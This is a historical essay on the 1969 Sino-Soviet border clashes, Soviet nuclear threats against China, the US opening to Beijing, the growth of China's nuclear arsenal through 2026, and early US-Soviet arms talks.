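In March 1969, the month Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defense, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, which forms part of their border. In August, a Soviet official asked how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Soviet leaders had refused to discuss such an attack when the Americans raised the idea in 1963 and 1964. Nixon visited Beijing less than three years after the border fighting.

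### The fighting at Zhenbao

On the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed the ice to the island and dug in. Late the next morning 20 to 30 Chinese border guards marched toward it in plain view, shouting Maoist slogans. A Soviet patrol came out to order them off, as patrols usually did. The front row of Chinese guards scattered, the second row opened fire, and the hidden soldiers joined in. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, finds that almost every account except official Chinese ones now calls this an ambush. Mao had approved the plan.

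China had reason to be nervous about the Soviet Union, which had been moving troops to their border since the mid-1960s. In August 1968 the Soviets invaded Czechoslovakia, then claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Gerson thinks Mao wanted to warn Moscow off with a single limited blow, and sees no sign that China's own nuclear weapons affected the decision.

Moscow saw the ambush as aggression and struck back on 15 March, most likely firing first this time. In nine hours of fighting against about 2,000 Chinese troops, Soviet forces used at least 50 tanks and armored carriers and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. Mao then reportedly told his army to stop fighting.

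Nobody has established how many soldiers died. Burr (2001), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, puts the Soviet dead on 2 March at about 50, while Russian accounts usually give 31. Estimates for 15 March vary even more. Gerson points out that the historian Thomas Robinson estimated 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties in one publication, but 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another.

### Soviet threats

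Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate over the border without looking weak. On 21 March Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Meanwhile, Soviet broadcasters told Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had nothing to match them. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow denied making one.

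Beijing was unimpressed at first. Zhou Enlai told Mao in April that the Soviets were putting on "an empty show of strength". In May China said it would negotiate if Moscow first admitted that the tsars had imposed the existing border through "unequal treaties". Moscow had refused to admit this in 1964.

The threats became more specific over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. That month Brezhnev publicly recalled Mao's 1957 remark about the death of half of mankind. In August Moscow put a former deputy head of its nuclear missile troops in command of its Far Eastern forces. On 13 August Soviet soldiers with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the region where China tested its bombs.

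### Davydov's question

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Davydov asked him "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said he could not predict exactly, but that Washington would be considerably concerned about a major conflict and would want to stay out of it.

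On 10 September Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Davydov was very unlikely to know what Soviet leaders were discussing, and that his questions were probably "curiosities rather than signals". Rogers put the chance of a Soviet strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". His analysts' reasons were similar to those in Robert Johnson's 1964 study of a possible American attack. Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, China could rebuild, and the attack might start a long war.

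Kissinger disagreed. "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly," he wrote in the margin of a staff memo, though he added that this did not mean they intended to attack. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the University of Michigan who had doubted the CIA's forecasts in 1964, had briefed him in California just before Davydov's lunch. Whiting had seen secret intelligence on the Soviet buildup and thought the deployments pointed to an attack, probably on China's nuclear sites. He stayed up all night to write a report that Kissinger could show Nixon. He also argued that a frightened China would need a relationship with Washington.

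William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote on 28 August that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster for the US" and might prove a "solution" to the Chinese nuclear problem. Kissinger called Hyland's analysis first rate but did not adopt this part of it as policy.

### Why Washington avoided any look of collusion

In July Nixon had asked for a study of what the United States should do if the Soviet Union and China fought, and Kissinger passed the order on to the departments in *National Security Study Memorandum 63*. Academic consultants who discussed a draft in late August advised the government to "avoid any whiff of collusion" with Moscow. They thought a Soviet strike would inflame Chinese nationalism, strengthen Mao and unsettle Asia and Europe. If Beijing believed that Washington had agreed to the strike, the United States would share the blame.

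Two of Kissinger's aides feared that Moscow might take American silence for acceptance. On 29 September Kissinger warned Nixon that the Soviets might be "using us to generate an impression" that they were consulting Washington in secret. He asked that American diplomats publicly deplore reports of a planned strike. Nixon initialed the request, but Burr could not establish whether the instructions ever went out, and by then the danger was passing.

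Hyland expected open support for China to provoke a "massively hostile" Soviet reaction, and Nixon was about to begin talks with Moscow on limiting nuclear weapons. The government therefore chose public neutrality, but Kissinger wanted to "lean toward China" within that policy through steps such as more trade. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had gone much further and told the Soviet ambassador that Nixon was ready to strike more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson found nothing in the American archives to support this. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued almost the reverse, that the administration would have accepted a Soviet attack on China in return for Moscow's help in ending the Vietnam War. Hyland's memo shows that at least one official could see benefits in a Sino-Soviet war, but the policy the government chose does not fit Tyler's theory well.

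American neutrality seems to have reassured Beijing. Zhou told the French ambassador he had noticed that Washington was not trying to worsen the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union.

### Was Moscow planning an attack?

Soviet officers almost certainly studied a strike on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defense Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use large nuclear weapons without restriction to end the Chinese threat for good. By his account, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, objected that a massive attack would mean world war, while a few bombs would leave China able to fight on. Shevchenko's memoir is not a reliable source for his own views in 1969, let alone Grechko's. In September of that year he told an American diplomat that the Kremlin would be willing to use large nuclear weapons, but the memoir presents him as much less hawkish.

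The Soviet bomber exercises are firmer evidence of preparation, and in late August American intelligence also noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can precede an attack. But a military can also do these things to frighten an enemy. And a government planning a surprise attack would be unwise to ask foreigners about it first, as Moscow asked the United States and Communist parties in Australia, Finland and Italy. French foreign minister Maurice Schumann told Nixon that the Soviets meant to "scare China stiff" and get it to negotiate. American intelligence agencies later came to much the same conclusion. Gerson agrees, and finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered launching a nuclear strike, though he thinks Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional one.

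The threats worked, at least in the short term. Kosygin asked for a meeting through the Vietnamese, Mao agreed on 10 September, and Kosygin flew to Beijing the next day and talked with Zhou at the airport. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger offered Nixon several explanations for the meeting, including that the frightened Chinese had requested it. Zhou told Kosygin that China had a small nuclear force and did not want war, but would fight "to the bitter end" if the Soviets bombed its nuclear bases. Beijing then dropped its demand about the unequal treaties, and in November CIA analysts wrote that it had "flinched".

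Gerson argues that China started to believe the threats on 27 August, when CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other Communist governments about a strike. On 27 and 28 August, Beijing ordered the country to prepare for war. But Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, so the first order probably went out before Helms spoke. Chinese officials had also been complaining since June about press reports of Soviet soundings. The killing of 38 soldiers on 13 August, which took Mao by surprise, is at least as good an explanation.

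China relied mainly on its army to discourage an attack. The CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, and Mao told an Australian Communist in November 1968 that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power". If the Soviets struck, he planned to draw them into a long ground war against 700 million people, which Soviet leaders seem to have dreaded. The Chinese Government's *Statement of the PRC 7 Oct 1969 Regarding Border Dispute 1974* (1969) said there was "no reason whatsoever" to fight over the border, but warned that a raid on China's strategic sites would mean war.

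By then the Soviet threats had frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow could have intended. They feared that the plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing on 19 October might carry nuclear weapons, so Mao and most of the leadership left the city. On 18 October Defense Minister Lin Biao, without first asking Mao, ordered the armed forces to prepare for a surprise attack and put the missile force on alert, the only time China is known to have done so. The alert included a type of missile that was not yet in service. The Soviet plane landed without incident and the talks began the next day, but if a Soviet officer had noticed the alert, he might have thought China was preparing to fire.

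### Messages through Pakistan and Romania

Nixon had wanted better relations with China even before the Zhenbao clash. A month earlier, on 1 February 1969, he told Kissinger to privately encourage the idea that his administration was exploring a rapprochement with the Chinese. The order appears in *China, 1969–1972* (2006), a State Department volume of documents. Richard Sneider, one of Kissinger's aides, suggested an easy way to carry it out. When Soviet diplomats said they were worried about American dealings with China, the Americans could decline to reassure them.

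This was a change from earlier practice. In *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, another aide, recalled that under President Johnson the State Department had routinely given the Soviet ambassador detailed records of the occasional talks between the American and Chinese ambassadors in Warsaw.

During a trip abroad in the summer of 1969, Nixon asked the leaders of Pakistan and Romania, who were on good terms with Beijing, to pass on his interest in a new relationship. In October Kissinger told China through Pakistan that the United States would withdraw its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. China then released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. The State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* records that on 19 December Pakistan's ambassador, Agha Hilaly, told Kissinger that the release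 was a direct reply, and that Kissinger said Washington appreciated this way of communicating.

China's leaders were reaching similar conclusions. In September 1969 four senior marshals whom Mao had asked to study the danger of war reported that Washington would not want Moscow to defeat China. One of them, Chen Yi, privately suggested high-level talks with the Americans. The Warsaw meetings resumed in January 1970, but China called off the next one in May after American troops entered Cambodia. The CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* reported that Moscow had been urging the "complete" isolation of Beijing and that Beijing's responses to American gestures worried Moscow.

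### From Kissinger's visit to the Shanghai Communiqué

In July 1971, while visiting Pakistan, Kissinger pretended to be ill and flew secretly to Beijing, where he spent two days with Zhou. On 15 July Nixon announced that he would go to China. According to the State Department, American government departments knew nothing of the secret initiative until that month. Sato, the Japanese prime minister who had relied on Johnson's nuclear assurance, received only minutes' notice of the announcement.

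Nixon's announcement further weakened Taiwan's hold on China's seat at the United Nations, which carried a Security Council veto. In January 1969 Chiang Kai-shek had warned the American ambassador of a "snowball effect" as Italy and Canada prepared to recognize Beijing. The United States still tried to keep a place for Taiwan. But on 25 October 1971, while Kissinger was in Beijing again to prepare Nixon's trip, the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to seat the People's Republic and expel Chiang's representatives.

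Nixon spent a week in China in February 1972. On the 27th the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué, which began with each side's own views, including their disagreements. The United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, and did not challenge that position. It restated its interest in a peaceful settlement and said its ultimate objective was to withdraw all its forces from the island. Both governments said that they would not seek "hegemony" in the Asia-Pacific region and would oppose any other country that did, by which they mainly meant the Soviet Union. The communiqué does not mention nuclear weapons.

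### An accommodation without an arms agreement

The Nixon administration tried to give Moscow and Beijing each a reason to seek better relations with Washington, a policy known as triangular diplomacy. It depended on the hostility between the two Communist powers, which could barely talk to each other while the United States could talk to both. Each feared that the other would align with the United States, and could reduce that danger by improving its own relations with Washington.

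Moscow had been slow to agree to a summit with Nixon, but it invited him within a month of the announcement about China, and the two governments announced his visit in October 1971. According to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIV*, Kissinger told White House staff that they had chosen to be open "so that both sides knew". The opening to China does not explain all the progress between Washington and Moscow in this period, because some of it began earlier. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists the main agreements, and the first, an agreed approach to the arms talks, dates from May 1971, two months before his secret trip. The agreement on access to Berlin that September concluded negotiations that had started in 1970.

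According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger routinely briefed the Chinese in detail on his talks with Soviet leaders and promised to tell Moscow nothing about his talks with China. On 6 July 1973, days after Brezhnev had visited the United States, Kissinger went through their conversations with Beijing's representative in Washington, including what Brezhnev had said about China. He was trying to calm Beijing the way Johnson's officials had tried to calm Moscow, by passing on what its rival said.

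None of this limited China's nuclear weapons. Nixon did not ask China to sign the test ban, join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or stop building missiles. The two governments had instead changed their views of how likely war was. In 1964 American officials had discussed attacking China's nuclear plants because they expected to face a hostile nuclear China in Asia for decades. By 1972 they wanted China to be strong enough to tie down Soviet divisions, and a small Chinese arsenal that could hit Soviet cities helped it do so. Some of the State Department's Soviet experts had made this argument in October 1963, but it had little effect then.

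The United States also withdrew its nuclear weapons from Taiwan in 1974, without a treaty or any matching Chinese step. After the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, they jointly ran listening posts in Xinjiang to monitor Soviet missile tests.

### Did the bomb bring the opening about?

Mao had wanted the bomb partly for the standing it would give China, and seven years after China's first test an American president asked to visit him. The bomb also made China more dangerous to leave isolated, but when Nixon wrote down his reasons in January 1969, he was thinking of its population. He did not want "800,000,000 living in angry isolation". A country that size would have mattered even without a bomb.

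The timing also counts against the idea that the bomb won China acceptance. France recognized Beijing in January 1964, nine months before the test. In 1965, in the first General Assembly vote after the test, countries split 47 to 47 on giving Beijing the Chinese seat. By 1968 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but its support had fallen to 44 votes, with 58 against. The violence of the Cultural Revolution had cost it support that the bomb did not win back.

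The split with Moscow explains China's side much better. In November 1968, three months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Beijing proposed reviving the Warsaw talks, though it canceled the meeting at short notice. It pursued contact with Washington more seriously after the crisis of 1969. In April 1970 the CIA reported that Zhou had signed a secret directive for a "limited flexible approach" to Washington, meant to unsettle Moscow. But the quarrel had been public since 1963, and it had brought China no closer to the United States while American forces were building up in Vietnam.

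Nixon was withdrawing American troops from South Vietnam. Their number fell from about 540,000 when he took office to fewer than 160,000 at the end of 1971, so China had less reason to fear an American attack from the south. Nixon also had a strong motive for going to China in his hope that Beijing and Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle. He got little of that help from Beijing, which went on arming Hanoi, and the North Vietnamese began a major offensive a month after he left China.

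The bomb probably influenced China's turn toward the United States mainly through the Soviet reaction to it. Soviet officials specifically threatened China's nuclear plants, which helped persuade Mao that he needed a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Without a bomb, China would still have faced a growing Soviet army on a disputed border, so an opening to the United States might well have come anyway, perhaps somewhat later. The Soviet Union got the border talks it wanted, but its threats also helped bring about the partnership it had been trying to prevent.

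### What stayed unregulated

China remained free to test, build and share nuclear weapons. It kept its pledge of no first use, but nobody could verify it, and the United States made no such pledge. American war plans continued to include Chinese targets into the early 1980s.

The two governments also had no agreed way to handle a military emergency between themselves. In November 1973 Kissinger offered Zhou a direct line for warning China of a Soviet missile attack. The Chinese did not take up the offer, and their leaders had no hotline to the White House until 1998. When Moscow proposed an agreement on preventing nuclear war, Washington kept Beijing informed. In a September 1972 note to a Chinese ambassador, summarized in the State Department's published documents, Kissinger set out what any discussion of nuclear weapons would have to take into account. But Washington was consulting China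 about other countries' promises, and China made none of its own.

The United States and China agreed to put off their most dangerous dispute, over Taiwan, which had led Washington to threaten China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The United States kept its defense treaty with the island until 1980, and Beijing never gave up the right to take it by force. Postponing the dispute was easier while both governments were more worried about the Soviet Union.

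## How did China behave once it had the bomb?

By the time Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, China had been a nuclear power for more than seven years and had done little of what Washington feared in 1964. It has now had the bomb for over sixty years. For most of that time it kept a small arsenal and stored the warheads away from the missiles, but since about 2020 it has been expanding the arsenal much faster.

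### The declaration of 1964

On the day of the test, China's leaders pledged no first use and said they wanted the bomb in order to break the nuclear powers' monopoly and eliminate nuclear weapons altogether (*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1964). "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," they wrote of the United States and its partners. They argued that once those countries' opponents had the bomb too, nuclear threats would lose their force and a complete ban would become more likely.

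China gave up little in 1964 by pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. It had no missile that could carry a bomb, and a nuclear attack on either superpower would have led to China's own destruction. A worldwide ban on first use would also have helped the weakest nuclear state most. Still, Beijing has never withdrawn the pledge, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry restated it in 2024. The argument about monopoly has proved weaker, since the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing for two decades after China's test.

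### Forecasts and conduct

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| China's neighbors would loosen their ties with Washington (State Department, 1961) | Japan, Thailand and the Philippines stayed American allies and recognized Beijing only after Nixon's visit |
| China might overestimate its strength and escalate a conflict to nuclear war (John Cary, 1962) | It has never used a nuclear weapon in war |
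| It would probe American resolve, perhaps at the offshore islands (Robert Johnson, 1963) | It did not try to take the islands |
| It could destroy four major American cities by 1975 (Pentagon officials, 1964) | It had no missile in service that could reach them until 1981 |
| It might share nuclear technology more freely than the superpowers (Henry Rowen, 1964) | It apparently gave Pakistan a bomb design and uranium in the early 1980s |

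China kept using force after it had the bomb. During the Vietnam War it rotated about 320,000 troops through North Vietnam, mostly to operate antiaircraft guns and repair railways. But in 1965 it told Washington through British diplomats that it would not start a war with the United States, though it would fight if attacked. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam, which had just signed a treaty with Moscow, and withdrew after about a month. It is hard to attribute these actions to the bomb, because China had already fought the United States in Korea and fought India in the Himalayas before it had one.

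Chinese officials rarely made nuclear threats of the kind Washington had expected. One apparent exception came in 1995, during a dispute over Taiwan. Chas Freeman, a former American official, reported that a Chinese general had told him the United States would not threaten China with nuclear weapons again, because Americans cared more about Los Angeles than Taipei. George Rathjens had made much the same point in 1964. By Freeman's account, the general was talking about deterring an American nuclear threat, which Beijing had always said was the bomb's purpose.

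### Where China took risks

In March 1969 China ambushed Soviet border guards at Zhenbao, even though the Soviet Union had about 10,000 warheads. The attack is hard to reconcile with the forecasts that China would be cautious. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, a study based on Chinese-language sources, that China then rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before proof-testing it. The Chinese military also proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. That October Lin Biao put the missile force on alert without first asking Mao.

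These events took place during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party, which threw the country into disorder from 1966. In October 1966, China test-fired a nuclear-armed missile several hundred miles across its own territory. If the missile had failed, it could have come down on a Chinese town. The Soviet Union had run a similar risk in 1956. China also kept testing in the atmosphere until October 1980, longer than any other country, and the fallout spread well beyond its borders.

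### Help to Pakistan

Rowen's fear about shared technology came closest to coming true. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, wrote that in 1982 China supplied the design of a simple bomb and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. The Washington Post published his account in 2009. Khan had a motive to implicate governments, because he had taken the blame for selling nuclear technology to other countries.

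Other evidence supports at least part of his story. In 1983 the State Department concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce bomb material and possibly design a weapon. Libya bought a bomb design from Khan's network, and inspectors found Chinese text in the papers when Libya gave up its weapons program. Beijing has denied helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

The online encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China* calls Chinese aid "instrumental" to Pakistan's program. That is probably fair for the bomb design, but Khan had brought the uranium enrichment technology from the Netherlands, where he had worked. If Khan's account is right, China gave Pakistan more direct help with a weapon than Moscow had given China, since Moscow never delivered even its teaching model. China most likely wanted to strengthen a rival of India.

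China had not yet joined the NPT in 1982, so it broke no treaty promise then. But in the mid-1990s, after it had joined, a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 magnets for enrichment machines. American officials said they had no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale. In May 1996 Beijing promised not to help nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors.

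### The arsenal from 1965 to 2026

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure for it is an outside estimate. In the table below, the figures up to 1980 come from *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*, an online compilation. The 2013 figures come from *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013), and the 2017 figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories in 2017* (2017). For 2026, the Chinese and Russian figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), and the American figure comes from El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). The figures from 2013 onward exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

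| Year | China | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 75 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1975 | 180 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
| 1980 | 205 | over 23,000 | 30,100 |
| 2013 | 250 | 4,650 | 4,480 |
| 2017 | 260 | 4,000 | 4,300 |
| 2026 | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

In 1965 the United States had about 6,000 warheads for every Chinese one. That ratio had fallen to 19 to one by 2013 and is now six to one. Most of the change since 1980 has come from American reductions, because China's arsenal grew by only about a quarter between 1980 and 2017.

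The growth in missiles is just as recent. Around 2000 China had about 20 ICBMs, its only missiles that could reach most of the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 475 ICBM launchers, of which over 300 may have missiles assigned. China also has six submarines with 12 missile tubes each.

American agencies long expected China's arsenal to grow faster than it did. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted in 1984 that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Federation of American Scientists, a private research group, once halved its estimate to about 200 and called past American projections "highly inflated".

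### How a small force could deter

Chinese leaders thought about deterrence in terms of cities. According to Zhang, Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhou Enlai had said in 1957 that China's force "should not be large". On this view, a few surviving weapons were enough to deter an attack, because nothing an enemy could gain would be worth losing several cities.

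Suppose, for example, that China has 20 missiles hidden in mountain tunnels, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so at least one survives 88 percent of the time. With five missiles, that falls to 41 percent. The result also depends on how well China hides them. If better satellites and more accurate weapons raise the attacker's odds to 99 percent per missile, the chance that at least one of the 20 survives is only 18 percent.

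China could keep the warheads apart from the missiles because it planned to retaliate after an attack, so it did not need to fire within minutes. Most warheads are still stored at a central site in the Qinling mountains or at regional sites. In a crisis, the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, would raise the alert level. Special units would then move warheads by road and rail to the missile brigades, whose crews would prepare to launch. A separate formal order would authorize the launch.

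Storing warheads apart from missiles lowers the risk of an accident or an unauthorized launch. It also makes China's pledge of no first use somewhat more believable, because China would have to move many warheads before it could strike first, and other countries might notice. The weakness is that an enemy could attack before the warheads reach the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to prepare.

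### Why did the arsenal stay small?

Poverty and technical difficulty limited China's arsenal at first. In 1965 China approved a plan to develop four types of missile in eight years, the last of them an ICBM, but it took twice that long to put the ICBM into service. Between 1980 and 2013, however, the Chinese economy grew more than tenfold, while the arsenal grew by only about 45 warheads.

A shortage of bomb material doesn't explain this either. For some thirty years, China probably had enough material for a much larger arsenal and chose not to build one. It stopped making plutonium for weapons in the 1980s or soon after. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that it still had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Kristensen and colleagues think these stocks could support about 1,000 warheads.

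Political turmoil is another explanation for the small arsenal. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* summarizes a 1973 report that traced disputes over the program to a split between Mao, who judged it by ideology, and Liu Shaoqi, who weighed its costs and benefits. Mao purged Liu in the Cultural Revolution, which also delayed missiles and made it dangerous for officers to debate strategy. But the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976, so it cannot explain why the arsenal stayed small for another four decades.

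Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, two American political scientists, put more weight on what the leaders believed. In 2010 they argued that Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting threats. China therefore sought "assured retaliation", enough survivable weapons to do unacceptable damage in reply, and saw no need to match other countries' arsenals. Fravel and Medeiros also accept that turmoil under Mao delayed a proper military doctrine. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's nuclear forces, argues that Chinese leaders cared much less than American ones about the technical details of deterrence. This would help explain why they long tolerated a force that a first strike might have destroyed.

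Zhang argues that each generation of Chinese leaders sized the nuclear force to counter the country's main enemy at the time. By the 1980s China could hit Soviet cities, so it stopped expanding its arsenal. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the United States was then nearly an ally. This argument explains the long pause in expansion better than poverty or turmoil does. It is also compatible with Fravel and Medeiros's view that Chinese leaders wanted enough weapons to retaliate, since those leaders still had to decide which country they might need to retaliate against.

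### The silo fields

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is adding about 30 more elsewhere for older liquid-fueled missiles. Together, these outnumber Russia's ICBM silos. The new silos are about three kilometers apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each, and most are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles.

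Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many of the silos contain missiles. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, though they may have missed it. They could reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so their own estimate of 620 partly depends on the Pentagon's.

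General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear forces, said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (quoted in Schneider, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, 2026). But China had not outpaced the predictions for 1994 and 2020. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it has stopped repeating an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would have to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

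China may also be starting to keep some of its weapons ready to launch. Kristensen and Korda think, partly from what American officials have told them, that up to 34 warheads may now be on missiles or submarines. The Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch its missiles on warning, before incoming warheads arrive. This would protect missiles in fixed silos but give Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

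### What Chinese and American officials say it is for

The Chinese government says its policy has not changed. In a November 2025 white paper it repeated its no-first-use pledge and said it kept its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". It has never said how large that minimum is, and it has barely acknowledged the silo fields. When Xi Jinping, China's leader, met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, he repeated China's 1964 call for nuclear weapons to be prohibited and destroyed, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*.

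Some American officials believe China wants to match the American nuclear arsenal, or to have weapons it could use to coerce its neighbors. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China will reach parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. But they report that Chinese officials have privately said China might use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

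In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation "completely groundless". International monitors had detected two very small seismic events near Lop Nur that day but could not tell what caused them. A Norwegian monitoring center said an earthquake was a possible cause.

Zhang thinks China is mainly trying to make sure it can still retaliate. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they worried about accurate American weapons and missile defenses. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles. If China had 20 ICBMs and an American strike destroyed 90 percent of them, the United States could fire 22 interceptors at each of the two left. If China had 400 ICBMs, 40 would survive the same strike. With one interceptor fired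 at each, and the 80 percent chance of interception used earlier for Sentinel, about eight would get through.

Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, puts more emphasis on politics. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, he argues that Chinese leaders thought their apparent weakness was making the United States more assertive, and hoped to undermine its confidence in its dominance. He adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know what the government's nuclear strategy is. He had already questioned, in a 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, whether China was still committed to its limited traditional goal.

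Zhang's explanation accounts well for the silos and early-warning satellites, but less well for the low-yield weapons that the Pentagon says China is probably developing, which would be more useful in a limited nuclear war. Even a force meant only for retaliation could make Beijing more confident in a crisis over Taiwan, so both explanations may be partly right.

### Were the old fears only early?

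Even if the officials who feared the worst in 1964 were right about China and wrong only about the date, that error weakens the case for what they proposed. Rowen had looked ahead to 1979, the year the United States and China would establish diplomatic relations. He expected an air attack to cause a delay of a few years, which could hardly have prevented a buildup that began more than half a century later. The attack might also have ruled out the partnership of the 1970s.

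Robert Johnson was mostly right to expect caution from China, but his argument depended on a gap between the two arsenals that has since narrowed. His study therefore does not show that China will remain cautious, though it might for the same reasons the Soviet Union usually did.

China kept its arsenal small for about half a century, while it had one main enemy at a time and, from the 1970s, good relations with the other superpower. It began to expand the arsenal when the United States became its main adversary and it had plenty of money. *Raising the minimum* (Goldstein 2022) calls this a "significant recalibration" of China's traditional strategy. Other governments can't infer much from China's doctrine about where the expansion will stop, because the doctrine allows both 250 warheads and 1,000. Beijing can say that the strategy is the same and only the minimum has risen.

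China has never used a nuclear weapon in war or withdrawn its no-first-use pledge. For decades other governments had some reason to trust that pledge because China kept its warheads in storage. If China starts keeping them on its silo-based missiles in peacetime, those governments will have to rely much more on its word.

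## What did a third nuclear power do to treaties between two?

Between 1972 and 2010 Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. None of the limits counted another country's weapons, though Britain, France and China could all hit Soviet cities by the 1970s. The last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. American officials said they did not want to prolong limits that left out China.

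### A Soviet proposal for joint action

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, soon after the war scare between Moscow and Beijing. In April 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called for measures to reduce the danger of war through "provocative attack by a third party". A third country might, for example, fire a missile that one superpower would blame on the other. According to the notes published with *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), a report by the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, Semenov suggested only one concrete measure, a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines, which would also have kept American submarines farther from the Soviet coast.

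The Americans avoided anything that looked like a partnership. In May they reworded a statement on accidental and unauthorized launches so it would not imply the "possible establishment of joint systems", according to a document published by the National Security Archive (1973).

In July Semenov privately went much further, proposing that the two governments agree to act together against a third power that was preparing or carrying out a provocative attack. He did not name China, but Kissinger took this as an invitation to join an alliance against it. Nixon was trying to open contact with Beijing at the time, and Washington refused.

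It is hard to tell how much the Soviets were thinking about China during these talks. Kissinger's records show Ambassador Dobrynin raising the subject insistently between 1969 and 1971, but Dobrynin's own reports mention it less often. Kissinger suggests that Moscow may have had a separate reporting channel for China. In June 1970 Kissinger wrote to Nixon that the limited agreement the Soviets had in mind would restrict missile defenses to stopping attacks by third countries. According to the U.S. State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" beside it.

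In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. This would help if a third country had fired a missile, but it did not commit the superpowers to do anything about that country.

### British and French submarines

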